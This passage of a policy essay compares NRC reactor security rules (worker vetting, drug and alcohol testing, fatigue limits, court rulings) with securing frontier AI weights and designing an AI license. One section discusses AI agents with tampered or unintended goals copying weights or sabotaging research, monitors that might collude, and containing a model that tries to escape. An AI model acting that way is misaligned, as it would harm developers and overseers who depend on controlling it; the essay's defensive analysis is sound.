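If the company rejects the electrician, it has to tell her why. She can submit more information and ask for an impartial review by company managers, independent of the first decision. She can't have unescorted access while she waits. She can also request the records behind the denial, though the company can remove the names of people who gave information about her.

Other plants will learn of the denial, so a mistake by one company could keep somebody out of the whole industry for some time. To help prevent this, the rule gives applicants the right to correct inaccurate information. If the company suspends a worker's access only because a check is late, it can't describe the suspension as a denial, and it must clear the worker's record once the check comes back clean.

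Even so, section 73.56 guarantees only an internal review. A company reconsidering its own denial has good reason to be cautious, since it will be blamed if the worker later damages the plant and will lose little by rejecting one person.

### Company vetting and government clearances

A security clearance involves many of the same checks, but a federal agency makes the decision and mainly judges whether the person can be trusted with government secrets. The standard questionnaire asks about foreign relatives, contacts and travel, and clearances are normally open only to US citizens. Section 73.56 doesn't require citizenship or specifically call for questions about foreign ties, though an owner can ask for more than it requires.

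Vetting by the company suits an industry that needs many contractors for short refueling jobs, because a plant can approve them without waiting for a government investigator. But the company wants the work done on time, and it doesn't have the intelligence files that might show that a seemingly ordinary applicant works for a foreign government.

Companies do most of the vetting of reactor workers, but the government decides who can hold the most sensitive jobs around material that could be used in a weapon. A separate NRC rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires certain facilities with such material to identify every job in which someone could steal it or endanger the public through sabotage, either alone or with help from people who lack the highest level of authorization. Workers in these jobs need that authorization, known as NRC-U, from the NRC.

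Parts of the company system could still expose a spy or a thief. Identity checks, former employers and references might reveal a false biography. A criminal record might show a history of theft, and a credit report might show money problems that could lead someone to accept a bribe. Colleagues might notice that an engineer keeps asking about systems outside her job.

A capable intelligence service would probably send someone with a real work history and no criminal record, or recruit an employee who had passed the checks years earlier. The vetting rule offers little protection against either, except that colleagues may notice something wrong. Limits on what each person can reach, such as the monthly list of who may enter vital areas, still help when vetting fails.

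### Who takes drug and alcohol tests, and when

The testing rules have a narrower purpose, which is to "deter and detect substance abuse" (eCFR, *Drug and alcohol testing*). They are in part 26 of title 10 (eCFR, *Fitness for Duty Programs*), along with the limits on working hours. At an operating plant, part 26 applies to anyone with unescorted access to protected areas, people who must report to the plant's emergency centers in an accident, and the staff who run the testing program.

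Workers take tests on five occasions:

- before they get access
- at random, without warning
- for cause, when someone's behavior or credible information suggests a problem
- after certain accidents and other events
- as follow-up, when they return after an earlier violation

The drug test covers marijuana, cocaine, amphetamines, opioids and some other drugs. According to the NRC's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023), a 2022 rule added MDMA and several prescription opioids, including oxycodone. It also lowered the amounts of cocaine and amphetamines that count as positive. For alcohol, workers take a breath test, and the limit gets stricter once they have been at work for an hour. They also can't drink in the five hours before a scheduled shift.

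A worker who tests positive for the first time loses access for at least 14 days. To return, the worker must be assessed by a specialist, follow any treatment plan and take follow-up tests. A worker loses access for at least five years after a second positive test, or for using or selling illegal drugs or drinking alcohol inside a protected area. Anyone who violates the policy again after a five-year denial is barred for life. These are minimum penalties, and a company can set harsher ones.

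Workers who cheat on a test are permanently banned the first time. The rule treats failing to provide enough urine without a medical reason as a refusal, which also brings a permanent ban. A worker who can't provide a sample within three hours currently has five business days to see a doctor, who decides whether there is a medical reason. The 2026 proposal would allow ten business days if the worker had a good explanation for the delay, which seems reasonable because the worker could otherwise be banned for life.

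Part of the proposal is stricter than the current rule. When a worker has taken someone else's prescription drug, the test is now confirmed as positive only if a medical examination also finds signs of abuse. The proposal would count the test as positive without those signs, as other federal testing programs do.

### What the tests find

U.S. nuclear plants reported 1,174 drug or alcohol testing violations in 2025, the most in five years, and 293 of them were attempts to cheat, according to the latest figures presented by NRC officials (Moltzen, 2026, *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*). The total is a count of violations, not the share of tests that came back positive, so it could rise simply because plants hired more contractors and therefore ran more tests.

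Older NRC figures, for 1997, show how much the rate depends on the reason for testing.

| Reason for test, 1997 | Tests | Positive | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 84,320 | 1,096 | 1.30% |
| Random | 60,829 | 172 | 0.28% |
| For cause | 722 | 149 | 20.64% |
| Follow-up | 3,296 | 31 | 0.94% |

The overall rate that year was just under 1 percent. Applicants tested positive more than four times as often as workers picked at random. This fits the idea that early screening keeps many drug users out, though knowing they could be tested at any time may also have deterred workers from using drugs. About one in five for-cause tests, which are prompted by suspicion, was positive, but there were so few of these tests that random testing still caught slightly more people.

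These rates are too old to describe today's workforce, and plants now test for more drugs. According to the agency's 2026 proposal, contractors test positive two to three times as often as the owners' employees, both before they get access and in random tests. The proposal doesn't give the underlying rates.

Positive results also leave out people who cheat successfully, and nobody knows how many do. According to the NRC, 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year are detected attempts to cheat. There were between 264 and 307 such attempts a year from 2017 to 2022, according to the agency's 2023 figures. Contractors made 94 to 98 percent of them, and about three-quarters came at the test before access.

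Most workers who cheat on drug tests submit a sample that isn't their own, such as synthetic urine. They can do this because workers normally provide urine in private. The proposal would let companies use saliva for any test, with the collector watching. Companies can now use saliva only when they already have grounds to watch the collection.

Saliva tests would remove the easiest way to cheat without making workers urinate in front of somebody. But saliva generally reveals drug use over a shorter period than urine, often only a day or two. An applicant who knows the date of a test might pass by abstaining for a few days, so saliva may work better for random tests than for pre-access tests, where most cheating happens.

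Companies also check for laboratory mistakes by sending in samples with known contents, disguised as workers' specimens. In April 2022 a laboratory reported one of these samples, which contained an opioid, as negative because an employee had entered the wrong testing code. The proposal would keep these blind tests but end the companies' annual audits of laboratories, which federal inspectors already visit twice a year. This is one of the safer cuts, since the blind samples check the results directly.

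### Halving random tests for most employees

Each year, a plant must currently conduct at least half as many random tests as there are people in its testing pool. The proposal would cut this rate to 25 percent for most of the owner's employees but keep it at 50 percent for contractors, licensed reactor operators, security personnel, the staff who run the testing program, and supervisors who direct safety or security work.

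Take an invented plant with 800 employees, 200 of them in these critical jobs, and 600 contractors.

| Group | People | Random tests a year now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees in critical jobs | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Other employees | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| Contractors | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,400 | 700 | 550 |

The plant would run 21 percent fewer random tests, all of the cut falling on the 600 employees outside the critical jobs.

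At a 50 percent rate, fewer than half the workers are tested each year, because people go back into the pool after a test and some are drawn more than once. If the plant draws names evenly through the year, an employee's chance of being tested at least once is about 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. Under the proposal, it would be about 22 percent. Over five years, the chance would fall from 92 percent to 71 percent.

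Across the industry, the change would remove an estimated 12,600 tests a year, implying that about 50,000 employees would move to the lower rate. At the 1997 positive rate for random tests, about 35 people would test positive in that many tests. The real figure could be lower, because that rate includes contractors, or higher, because today's tests cover more drugs. Either way, the direct loss in detections looks small compared with 1,174 violations.

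The larger uncertainty is whether the lower testing rate would deter employees enough. Part 26 makes companies report their tests, results and cheating attempts every year, and the agency bases the cut on about 35 years of these data, which show that employees rarely test positive or cheat. But those employees faced the 50 percent rate, so the data don't show how they would behave at 25 percent. Contractors test positive more often at the same rate, so something besides the rate must explain the difference between the groups. That supports treating the groups differently, but it doesn't show that 25 percent is high enough for employees.

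New York State similarly complained in its comments that the agency had offered no "substantive analysis" to support the cut and should study the likely effects first. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a union with many members at nuclear plants, also criticized the changes. Trying the lower rate at a few plants first would have been an obvious way to test its effects.

Moltzen illustrates the value of random testing with the case of a licensed operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The operator took a random test on July 17, 2025, and worked at the reactor two days later. On July 28 the laboratory reported cocaine in his sample, well above the federal limit. He tested positive again two months later when he tried to regain access. No supervisor had reported a reason to test him, so without the random test he might have gone on working. But licensed operators would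 still be tested at the 50 percent rate, so his case is weak evidence about the employees whose rate would fall. A random test also may not keep an impaired worker off the next shift, since the result can take more than a week.

### Smaller reactors and construction sites

Random tests are harder to keep unpredictable at a plant with very few staff. If only eight people work there and four have already been tested this year, the others may be able to guess that they will be tested soon. The 2026 proposal would make such plants join other companies in a testing pool run by an outside administrator, as many independent truck drivers already do.

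A separate proposal of May 2026 would create an alternative program for microreactors and other reactors with low accident risks. The law firm Pillsbury reports that owners of these reactors could also use hair tests, or scanners at the entrance that passively check people for drugs or alcohol. A positive result from either would normally lead to a for-cause test rather than directly to a penalty. Pillsbury expects unions may resist the scanners. Some owners could design their own program. They would have to show either that radiation doses after an accident would stay within 1 rem, a fairly low dose, even if operators did nothing, or that no credible operator or maintenance error could push doses above that level.

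Owners building new plants now have to start full vetting and most of the fitness-for-duty program before nuclear fuel arrives on site. The June proposal would let them wait until they are about to load the fuel into the reactor. The agency argues that fresh fuel is no more dangerous in storage at the plant than it was on the truck. Companies could also escort short-term construction workers instead of putting them through a testing program.

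### Fatigue limits

Part 26 limits the working hours of operators, guards, maintenance workers and some others whose mistakes could quickly affect safety or security. They can't work more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, or 72 hours in any seven days. They normally need ten hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in every nine days.

A worker could stay within those limits and still be exhausted after a month, so plants must also meet a longer-term limit. They can either guarantee a minimum number of days off or keep average hours to 54 a week over up to six weeks. Under the second option, a guard on 12-hour shifts could work at most 27 shifts in six weeks. Different limits apply during refueling.

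A company can waive the limits for a worker only to prevent or deal with a threat to safety or security. The proposal would add an exception for "sequestration" events, such as a severe storm or a pandemic, when staff have to stay at the plant. The company could then use alternative controls, similar to those the agency allowed during COVID-19, for up to 60 days.

Companies would also stop sending the agency annual reports on fatigue. The agency says waivers have become less common since the limits began in 2009, which shows that the limits work. Inspectors could still read the records at each plant, but a rise in waivers across the industry would be harder to notice.

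Fatigue and alcohol limits contribute to security mainly by keeping guards and operators alert, and a spy who was rested and sober would meet them all. Drug tests have a slightly wider use, because a worker who hides illegal drug use might be open to blackmail, and one who brings synthetic urine to a test has shown a willingness to deceive the company. However, the tests would not identify a thief who doesn't use drugs.

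### Random testing in court

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches by the government, and a compulsory urine test counts as a search. The amendment doesn't usually restrict testing by private companies, but in 1989 the Supreme Court applied it to tests that private railroads carried out under federal safety rules. The same reasoning covers tests that the NRC requires. Random testing is harder to justify than testing for cause, because the employer has no reason to suspect the person it picks.

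In *Rushton v. Nebraska Public Power District* (1988), workers challenged random testing at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska. The Fourth Amendment applied because a public body owned the plant, even though the NRC did not require such programs until 1989. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the testing, reasoning that people who choose to work in such a heavily regulated and dangerous industry can expect less privacy, and that the public has a very strong interest in their being sober. Random selection also helped the owner's case because it kept managers from singling out workers they disliked.

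The second case, *IBEW Local 1245 v. NRC* (1992), applied this argument to workers whose jobs seemed much less dangerous than an operator's. The union objected to random tests for clerical, warehouse and maintenance workers at the privately owned Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Ninth Circuit upheld the tests, accepting the NRC's view that workers with unescorted access to a protected area could endanger the plant if impaired.

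Both courts based their rulings on the harm an impaired worker could do to a reactor and the people living near it. They did not have to decide whether the government could require random drug tests to protect a company's secrets from theft.

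## Where does the comparison between reactors and AI developers hold, and where does it fail?

The main reason to treat reactor owners and frontier AI developers alike is that people unconnected to the company may suffer if it fails to stop an attack. The two differ a good deal in who attacks them, what the attackers want, and where the companies keep what they have to guard.

### What the two industries share

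A damaged reactor would harm outsiders by releasing radiation, while a stolen model would harm them through the actions of whoever had the copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove those safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

Engineers can estimate how much radiation would escape from a damaged reactor core, but nobody can make a similar estimate of the harm from a stolen AI model. That harm would depend on what the model could do, who had it, and whether an equally capable model was already free to download. The comparison therefore suits a developer's most capable models much better than its older ones.

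Neither kind of company has a commercial reason to pay for full protection, and competition makes this worse for AI developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry for models that could, for example, automate the work of top research teams. But the company says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. If one company paused to add protections while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument conveniently excuses Anthropic from spending the money, but in making it the company also admits that voluntary action may not produce the security it recommends. A license would bind every American developer, but not foreign ones.

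The government also knows more than the companies about likely attackers. The NRC's analysts rely on intelligence agencies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that an AI regulator could similarly draw on the national security community, which knows about state attackers that may be unfamiliar to many companies.

In 1954, the US government knew more about reactors than any private company did, because it had paid for the first ones. Frontier AI has instead been led by private companies, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that researchers regularly raise this difference. An AI regulator would therefore start out knowing less than its licensees about the technology it was trying to protect.

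### Theft leaves the original in place

Power reactor rules mainly aim to prevent sabotage, which is hard to miss. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer might not notice for months. A late response also does less good after a theft of weights than after an attack on a reactor. Police who retake a reactor an hour after an attack may still prevent a meltdown, but nobody can retrieve a file that has already left the country. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), other countries can also fairly easily notice a nuclear program's large movements of fuel, centrifuges and scientists.

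Developers can still slow a thief down, much as strong doors do at a reactor, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit that would work even if the other defenses failed. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 1 megabyte per second, copying them all would take about 23 days, even if the thief used the entire connection.

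Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security* that a speed limit does nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, which can be just a couple of lines of code. She also expects sabotage to matter more as AI systems take over AI research. A rival that had already caught up would have little reason to steal a model but could gain a lot by ruining the next one. Quiet tampering with training might waste months of computing before anyone noticed. The reactor rules' provisions on sabotage are therefore relevant to AI too, but an AI developer may have to look for damage that sets off no alarm.

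### The attackers the reactor rules leave out

Section 50.13 excuses reactor owners from designing their plants to withstand attacks by foreign states. This exclusion matters less in peacetime, because a country that bombed a reactor would start a war. But foreign intelligence services steal secrets in peacetime too, and no army protects a company's computer network from them.

The reactor threat is much smaller than the attacker Thiergart and colleagues describe. That attacker is comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known and who spend years on one operation. It has a budget of up to $1 billion and can use access that a state has built up over decades.

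Anthropic's commitments have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) aims for its most powerful models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard behind that aim to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. An AI law that copied the reactor exclusion would make this gap permanent.

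### Many sites, some of them belonging to others

A reactor owner fences each plant and decides who enters, while a frontier developer often rents its computers from other companies. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Anthropic has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers. The guards and technicians at a rented data center may work for the provider, so a rule that required only the developer to vet its staff would miss people who could reach the machines. As Anthropic builds more of its own data centers, it will face some of the same physical security problems as a reactor owner. In October 2026 it added a goal for data center security.

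The draft SL5 standard proposes something like a reactor's vital area for an AI company's dispersed systems. The company's most sensitive network could cover several sites but would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, the computers that handle model weights would be in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building. The company would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

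Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether encrypted long-distance connections could keep out a state attacker. If the connections can't, developers might have to change how they train models across several data centers, or stop training across sites. Reactor owners don't face this tradeoff, because a reactor doesn't need to exchange fuel with another plant while it runs.

### Old rules and new models

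Developing a nuclear plant often takes ten to twenty years, according to a report by Guerra and Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. By contrast, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. The NRC's 2009 security rule took 29 months from proposal to final text, long enough for seven doublings at that rate.

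A performance-based rule would stay useful longer than one that named specific models or hacking techniques, provided the regulator could update its definition of the threat without a new rulemaking.

Some of the defenses take years to build, though. Chip designers have to add security features before a chip goes into production, and shielded buildings can't be built in a few weeks. These delays are a reason to act before a dangerous model exists, but acting early means that developers and regulators have to guess which defenses they will need.

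Model weights can lose their value quickly, whereas spent fuel stays dangerous for a very long time. Guarding a model against spies has little point once anyone can download a better one. An AI rule would therefore need a way to lower a model's protection, while reactor rules seldom have to lower protection for a plant that is still running.

### Insiders that are not people

An AI agent that writes code and runs experiments on a developer's network may have as much access as a trusted employee. If an attacker had tampered with it, or training had given it goals the developer didn't intend, it could copy weights or sabotage research. Most of the vetting that nuclear workers go through, such as checks with former employers, credit checks and drug tests, can't be used on an AI agent.

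Other parts of the reactor rules carry over better. A developer could require a second person's approval before an agent accessed the weights, as plants do before an alarm operator turns off a sensor. Insiders may even be easier to monitor when they are software, because a company can record everything they do on its systems. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by people and models.

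Such monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff are supposed to pause the work if the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary and they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

AI systems used as monitors could also fail together. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of the risk of collusion when companies use AI to assess their internal models. Thiergart doubts that any system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, and argues for strong containment mainly because it would give more time. Reactor owners have no equivalent problem, because nuclear fuel doesn't try to escape.

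### Are fuel plants a closer match?

Fuel plants with weapons-usable material must prevent theft, and the government authorizes some of their workers. As written, these rules are closer than the reactor rules to what a frontier AI developer would need.

But these plants also do classified government work. The two that hold large stocks of highly enriched uranium under NRC licenses are BWX Technologies' plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, and the plant its subsidiary Nuclear Fuel Services runs in Erwin, Tennessee. Both make fuel for the Navy's reactors. They already have clearances and a government customer, which presumably pays for much of their security through its contracts.

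Their NRC licenses still require them to prevent theft, so they are a useful legal precedent. But they are poor evidence that a company selling only to the public could afford to follow such rules or find enough staff who would accept them. Power reactors are better evidence of this, even though their owners mainly guard against sabotage rather than theft.

Uranium is also easier to track than a model file, because an inventory can reveal that some uranium is missing, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place.

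### How well developers protect weights now

Public estimates put frontier developers around SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged them broadly equivalent to SL3, though it noted that Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure, which allows only approved software to run. These are informed guesses, because no regulator tests developers and publishes the results, as the NRC has done for reactors with its mock attacks.

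The essay also lists several recent lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 a misconfigured website system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model early, and the company later exposed the source code of its Claude Code program by mistake. In April an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began a limited release. None of these was a reported theft of weights, but they suggest that a patient intelligence service would find openings.

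Anthropic publishes more about its plans than most companies, so its roadmap gives some idea of how hard the next steps are. The company aims to complete a "strong majority" of its listed security improvements by July 2027. It also planned a more ambitious small-scale trial of extreme security, including isolated networks. In May 2026 it postponed the trial's first phase from May 15 to September 30 to concentrate on ordinary improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

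By October, Anthropic had built prototypes and was more positive. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Most of its effort had gone into measuring how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it had not concentrated on the physical security that isolation would require.

The delay may have been sensible, since basic weaknesses deserve attention first, but the company decided on it alone. Anthropic calls its roadmap goals public targets and "not hard commitments", whereas a reactor owner's approved security plan is binding.

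OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, before any release, if a model reaches a capability level the company calls Critical. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the principle but says OpenAI's details are vague or missing. In August 2026, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI required stronger isolation for risky research, kept many jobs paused until they met the new standard, and reported "great cost and delays".

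OpenAI took those steps largely to keep its models from getting out. Isolated networks should also hinder thieves, but OpenAI did not say what level of outside attacker its research systems could now withstand. Still, its experience shows that a leading developer can tighten security within weeks when it is worried enough to accept the delay.

### Writing a standard for defense against states

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, has made the most detailed attempt to describe what full protection would require. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a technical standard, a roadmap and working prototypes among the group's planned products. The first draft of the standard came out in March 2026.

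The draft is much stricter than the reactor rules in several respects.

| Subject | Existing power reactor rules | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Armed ground team with inside help, plus a cyberattack of unstated skill | The most capable states' top-priority operations |
| What the owner must protect | Reactor core and spent fuel | Secrecy, integrity and availability of models and key research |
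| Working alone in the most sensitive areas | Allowed unless there is a credible threat to the site | Never allowed |
| Repeat background checks | Every three or five years | Every 13 to 18 months |
| Force | Condition of the license | Voluntary |

Racks holding the weights would need shielding that cuts escaping electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because a state might reconstruct secrets from those signals. Staff would fill in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire. Those with more access would have to report foreign contacts, and those at higher levels would also have to report travel.

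Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation to vet people well enough. Congress has already given reactor owners a small part of this help through the FBI fingerprint checks.

Government clearances might not suit AI companies. Thiergart says they are too slow for the industry and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens. The kind of vetting that reactor owners do themselves would suit AI companies better on both counts.

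Some of the technology isn't ready either, so nobody could meet an immediate legal duty to stop every state attack. Thiergart and colleagues say that makers of commercial AI chips don't design the chips' security features to resist physical attack, and that nobody can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. Thiergart has also asked whether a company could keep serving customers at SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national effort to reach that level.

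The draft's contributors include security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, though they don't necessarily endorse every part. A standard written without such people would probably be unworkable. But if a regulator adopted the draft, the companies would have helped define the attack they must defeat, which GAO criticized in the NRC's 2003 revision of the design basis threat.

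### The published case for and against the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, arms races and international bodies, which have little to do with guarding a company's property. A newer group covers domestic regulation and treats the NRC as one possible blueprint. Several of its writers want a single outside regulator, and one proposal would require developers to show that they are keeping risks below set limits.

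De La Bruyère and Picarsic go further in The National Interest and take the 1954 act itself as a model, but its history is a less encouraging precedent for an AI license. The act let private companies enter a new business in return for accepting regulation. AI developers are already in business, so a licensing law would take away a freedom they have and offer them much less in return.

Critics reply that AI is general-purpose software, that it changes quickly, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. AI's generality is a good reason not to license every use of it. It has less force as an objection to a rule about guarding weights, since a company can secure a file without deciding what its customers may do with the model. The disagreement about danger is harder to answer, because a regulator can't say how much protection is adequate without some agreement on what someone could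 do with a stolen model.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can show which policies won't work for AI. That is a reasonable argument for studying nuclear history, but not for copying any particular rule.

Opponents of licensing also argue that it would entrench large firms. Security has high fixed costs, as the ten-responder minimum shows for small reactors, and a start-up would find an isolated data center much harder to afford than Anthropic or Google would. Anthropic says that any such system should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A threshold based on capability would exempt most small companies, but it wouldn't help one trying to catch up with the leaders.

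Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related dispute over whether to regulate models or their uses. Supporters of regulating uses say it spares developers burdensome licenses. The essay argues that rules on uses can be just as onerous, often more so, and makes a case for regulating the large developers themselves.

*How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* argues that AI companies constantly refer to nuclear safety and so should accept nuclear-style rules, yet they resist even the EU's far less demanding AI Act. Guerra and Khlaaf add that AI companies' demand for electricity has put pressure on regulators to approve reactors faster and reconsider long-established safety principles. If they are right, AI companies are helping to weaken the NRC rules that might one day be a model for regulating them.

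## Who would need an AI license, from which agency and under what standard?

A frontier developer in the United States needs no license to train, keep or sell a model, and no regulator approves its security plan. Three states regulate the largest developers, mainly by making them publish documents.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it stops insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without authorization, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, has almost the same requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows both California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act. These laws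 let the developer choose its own security practices, so a company with weak ones could apparently comply by describing them.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The controls it describes concern what models can do and whether they misbehave, and it mentions no standard for preventing theft.

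The administration's restrictions of June 2026 looked more like licensing. President Trump's order of June 2 set up voluntary government vetting for up to a month before release, as Newsday (2026) reported, and explicitly did not create a mandatory license. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a license in practice. But the restrictions controlled who could use a model and when, and set no public requirement for guards or staff vetting. The framework behind them was still secret on September 9, when a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the president to publish it.

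The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which is pending in Congress, would license the outside organizations that assess the very largest AI developers, but not the developers themselves. It would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have to report unauthorized access to model weights within 72 hours. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a cosponsor wanted a committee vote in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

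### What to forbid

The Atomic Energy Act bans making, possessing or running a reactor without a license. The closest equivalents for AI are training a model, possessing its weights and deploying it.

A ban on unlicensed deployment would resemble ordinary product approval, but it would come too late to prevent theft. A thief can take the weights as soon as training produces them, and a developer may use a model internally for months before selling access to it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover these earlier stages by letting the Commerce secretary restrict a model's development and internal use, as well as its deployment, after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe.

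A ban on unlicensed training would require security to be in place before there was a model to steal. However, regulators would have to forecast what the model could do, because nobody knows exactly until it exists. Developers also keep improving models after the main training run, so the law would have to define when one run ends and the next begins. And the ban would not cover a company that acquired a finished model.

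Banning possession of covered weights without a license would address the danger most directly. The ban would apply to a cloud company that stores a copy and a firm that buys a bankrupt developer's assets. It would also let prosecutors charge a thief without proving how the thief got the file. It would need to be limited to people who know they have the weights, since a cloud provider normally can't see inside a customer's encrypted files.

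A drafter worried about theft would do best to forbid both training a model without a license and knowingly possessing one without a license. Deployment raises separate questions, such as what customers may ask a model to do, which a security law can leave out.

### The company, the model or the building

Each commercial reactor has its own operating license, which names the company and the site. This works because a reactor stays in one place for decades.

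Licensing the AI developer makes more sense than licensing each of its models. A developer has many versions of a model at any time and replaces them often, so a regulator that licensed each one would constantly be processing amendments. Staff vetting, internal networks and management are also much the same whichever model the company is working on.

AI developers often rent their data centers. If one trains a model at a cloud provider's site in Ohio, keeps a backup at another in Oregon, and serves customers from 30 more, a license issued to the developer wouldn't directly cover the provider's technicians at any of the 32 sites. The developer could pass the duties on by contract, as reactor owners do with contractors that do vetting, but a start-up has little power to dictate terms to one of the largest companies in the world.

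California came close to regulating computing providers too. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers, among other duties. Under the laws that followed, California and New York regulate only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). Even the European Union's negotiators never considered extending duties to computing providers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that data centers report how customers use their computers, which would at least help a regulator find unlicensed training.

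It would probably be better to license the developer and require a separate permit for each building that holds covered weights, issued to the building's operator. The developer could then move weights only to a site with a permit. That rule would also limit transfers to data centers abroad, where American inspectors have no authority. It would give developers a reason to keep weights in fewer places, which would make service somewhat slower for distant customers. Small cloud providers might decide that a permit isn't worth the expense and lose business to the largest ones.

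### How nuclear law grades material

Nuclear regulation doesn't treat every quantity of dangerous material alike. For weapons-usable material, the NRC's regulations use a simple formula:

score = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium counts toward the score only if it is enriched to at least 20 percent. Material that scores 5,000 or more falls into the top category, which has the strictest rules against theft. A plant with 1,000 grams of uranium-235 and 2,000 grams of plutonium scores 1,000 + 2.5 × 2,000, or 6,000, which puts it in the top category. The plutonium alone would score 5,000 and still qualify. A plant with only 1,500 grams of plutonium scores 3,750 and falls into a middle category with lighter rules.

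The multiplier is used because a bomb needs less plutonium than uranium-235. It also prevents a company from escaping the strictest rules by holding several materials, each below its own limit.

The NRC's formula still works because a kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb maker now as it was fifty years ago, and an inspector can weigh it. No measurement of an AI model is that stable. Even so, an AI law could copy the NRC's structure, with several grades of protection and a published rule for assigning them, so that the heaviest duties fall on very few companies.

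### Thresholds for AI models

Legislators have mostly used computing power and money to decide who is covered.

| Threshold | Example | When the developer knows | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10^26 operations in training, in California | Before training | Efficient models fall below it while ordinary ones rise above it |
| Spending | $1 billion on AI development in 36 months, part of the FRONTIER Act's test for large developers | From budgets | Inflation brings in more firms; cheaper computing lets some models out |
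| Revenue | More than $500 million in the preceding year, in California and Illinois | After the year ends | Misses rich start-ups with no sales |
| Tested capability | The EU's power to designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk | Usually after training | Stays tied to the danger if the tests keep up |

Computing power is a reasonable first filter because a developer can estimate it in advance, and the chips and electricity are hard to hide. But suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and about 6 × 10^24 in four, which is below even the EU's 10^25 threshold for its strictest duties. Meanwhile, the leading developers would be using far more, so a model at the old threshold might be unremarkable but still subject to the full set of rules.

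Outsiders also have trouble counting the models above a compute threshold. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS found that only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The list didn't include Mythos, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Mythos may be missing only because nobody outside Anthropic had a good estimate of its compute, so a regulator would have to require developers to report their figures and be able to check them.

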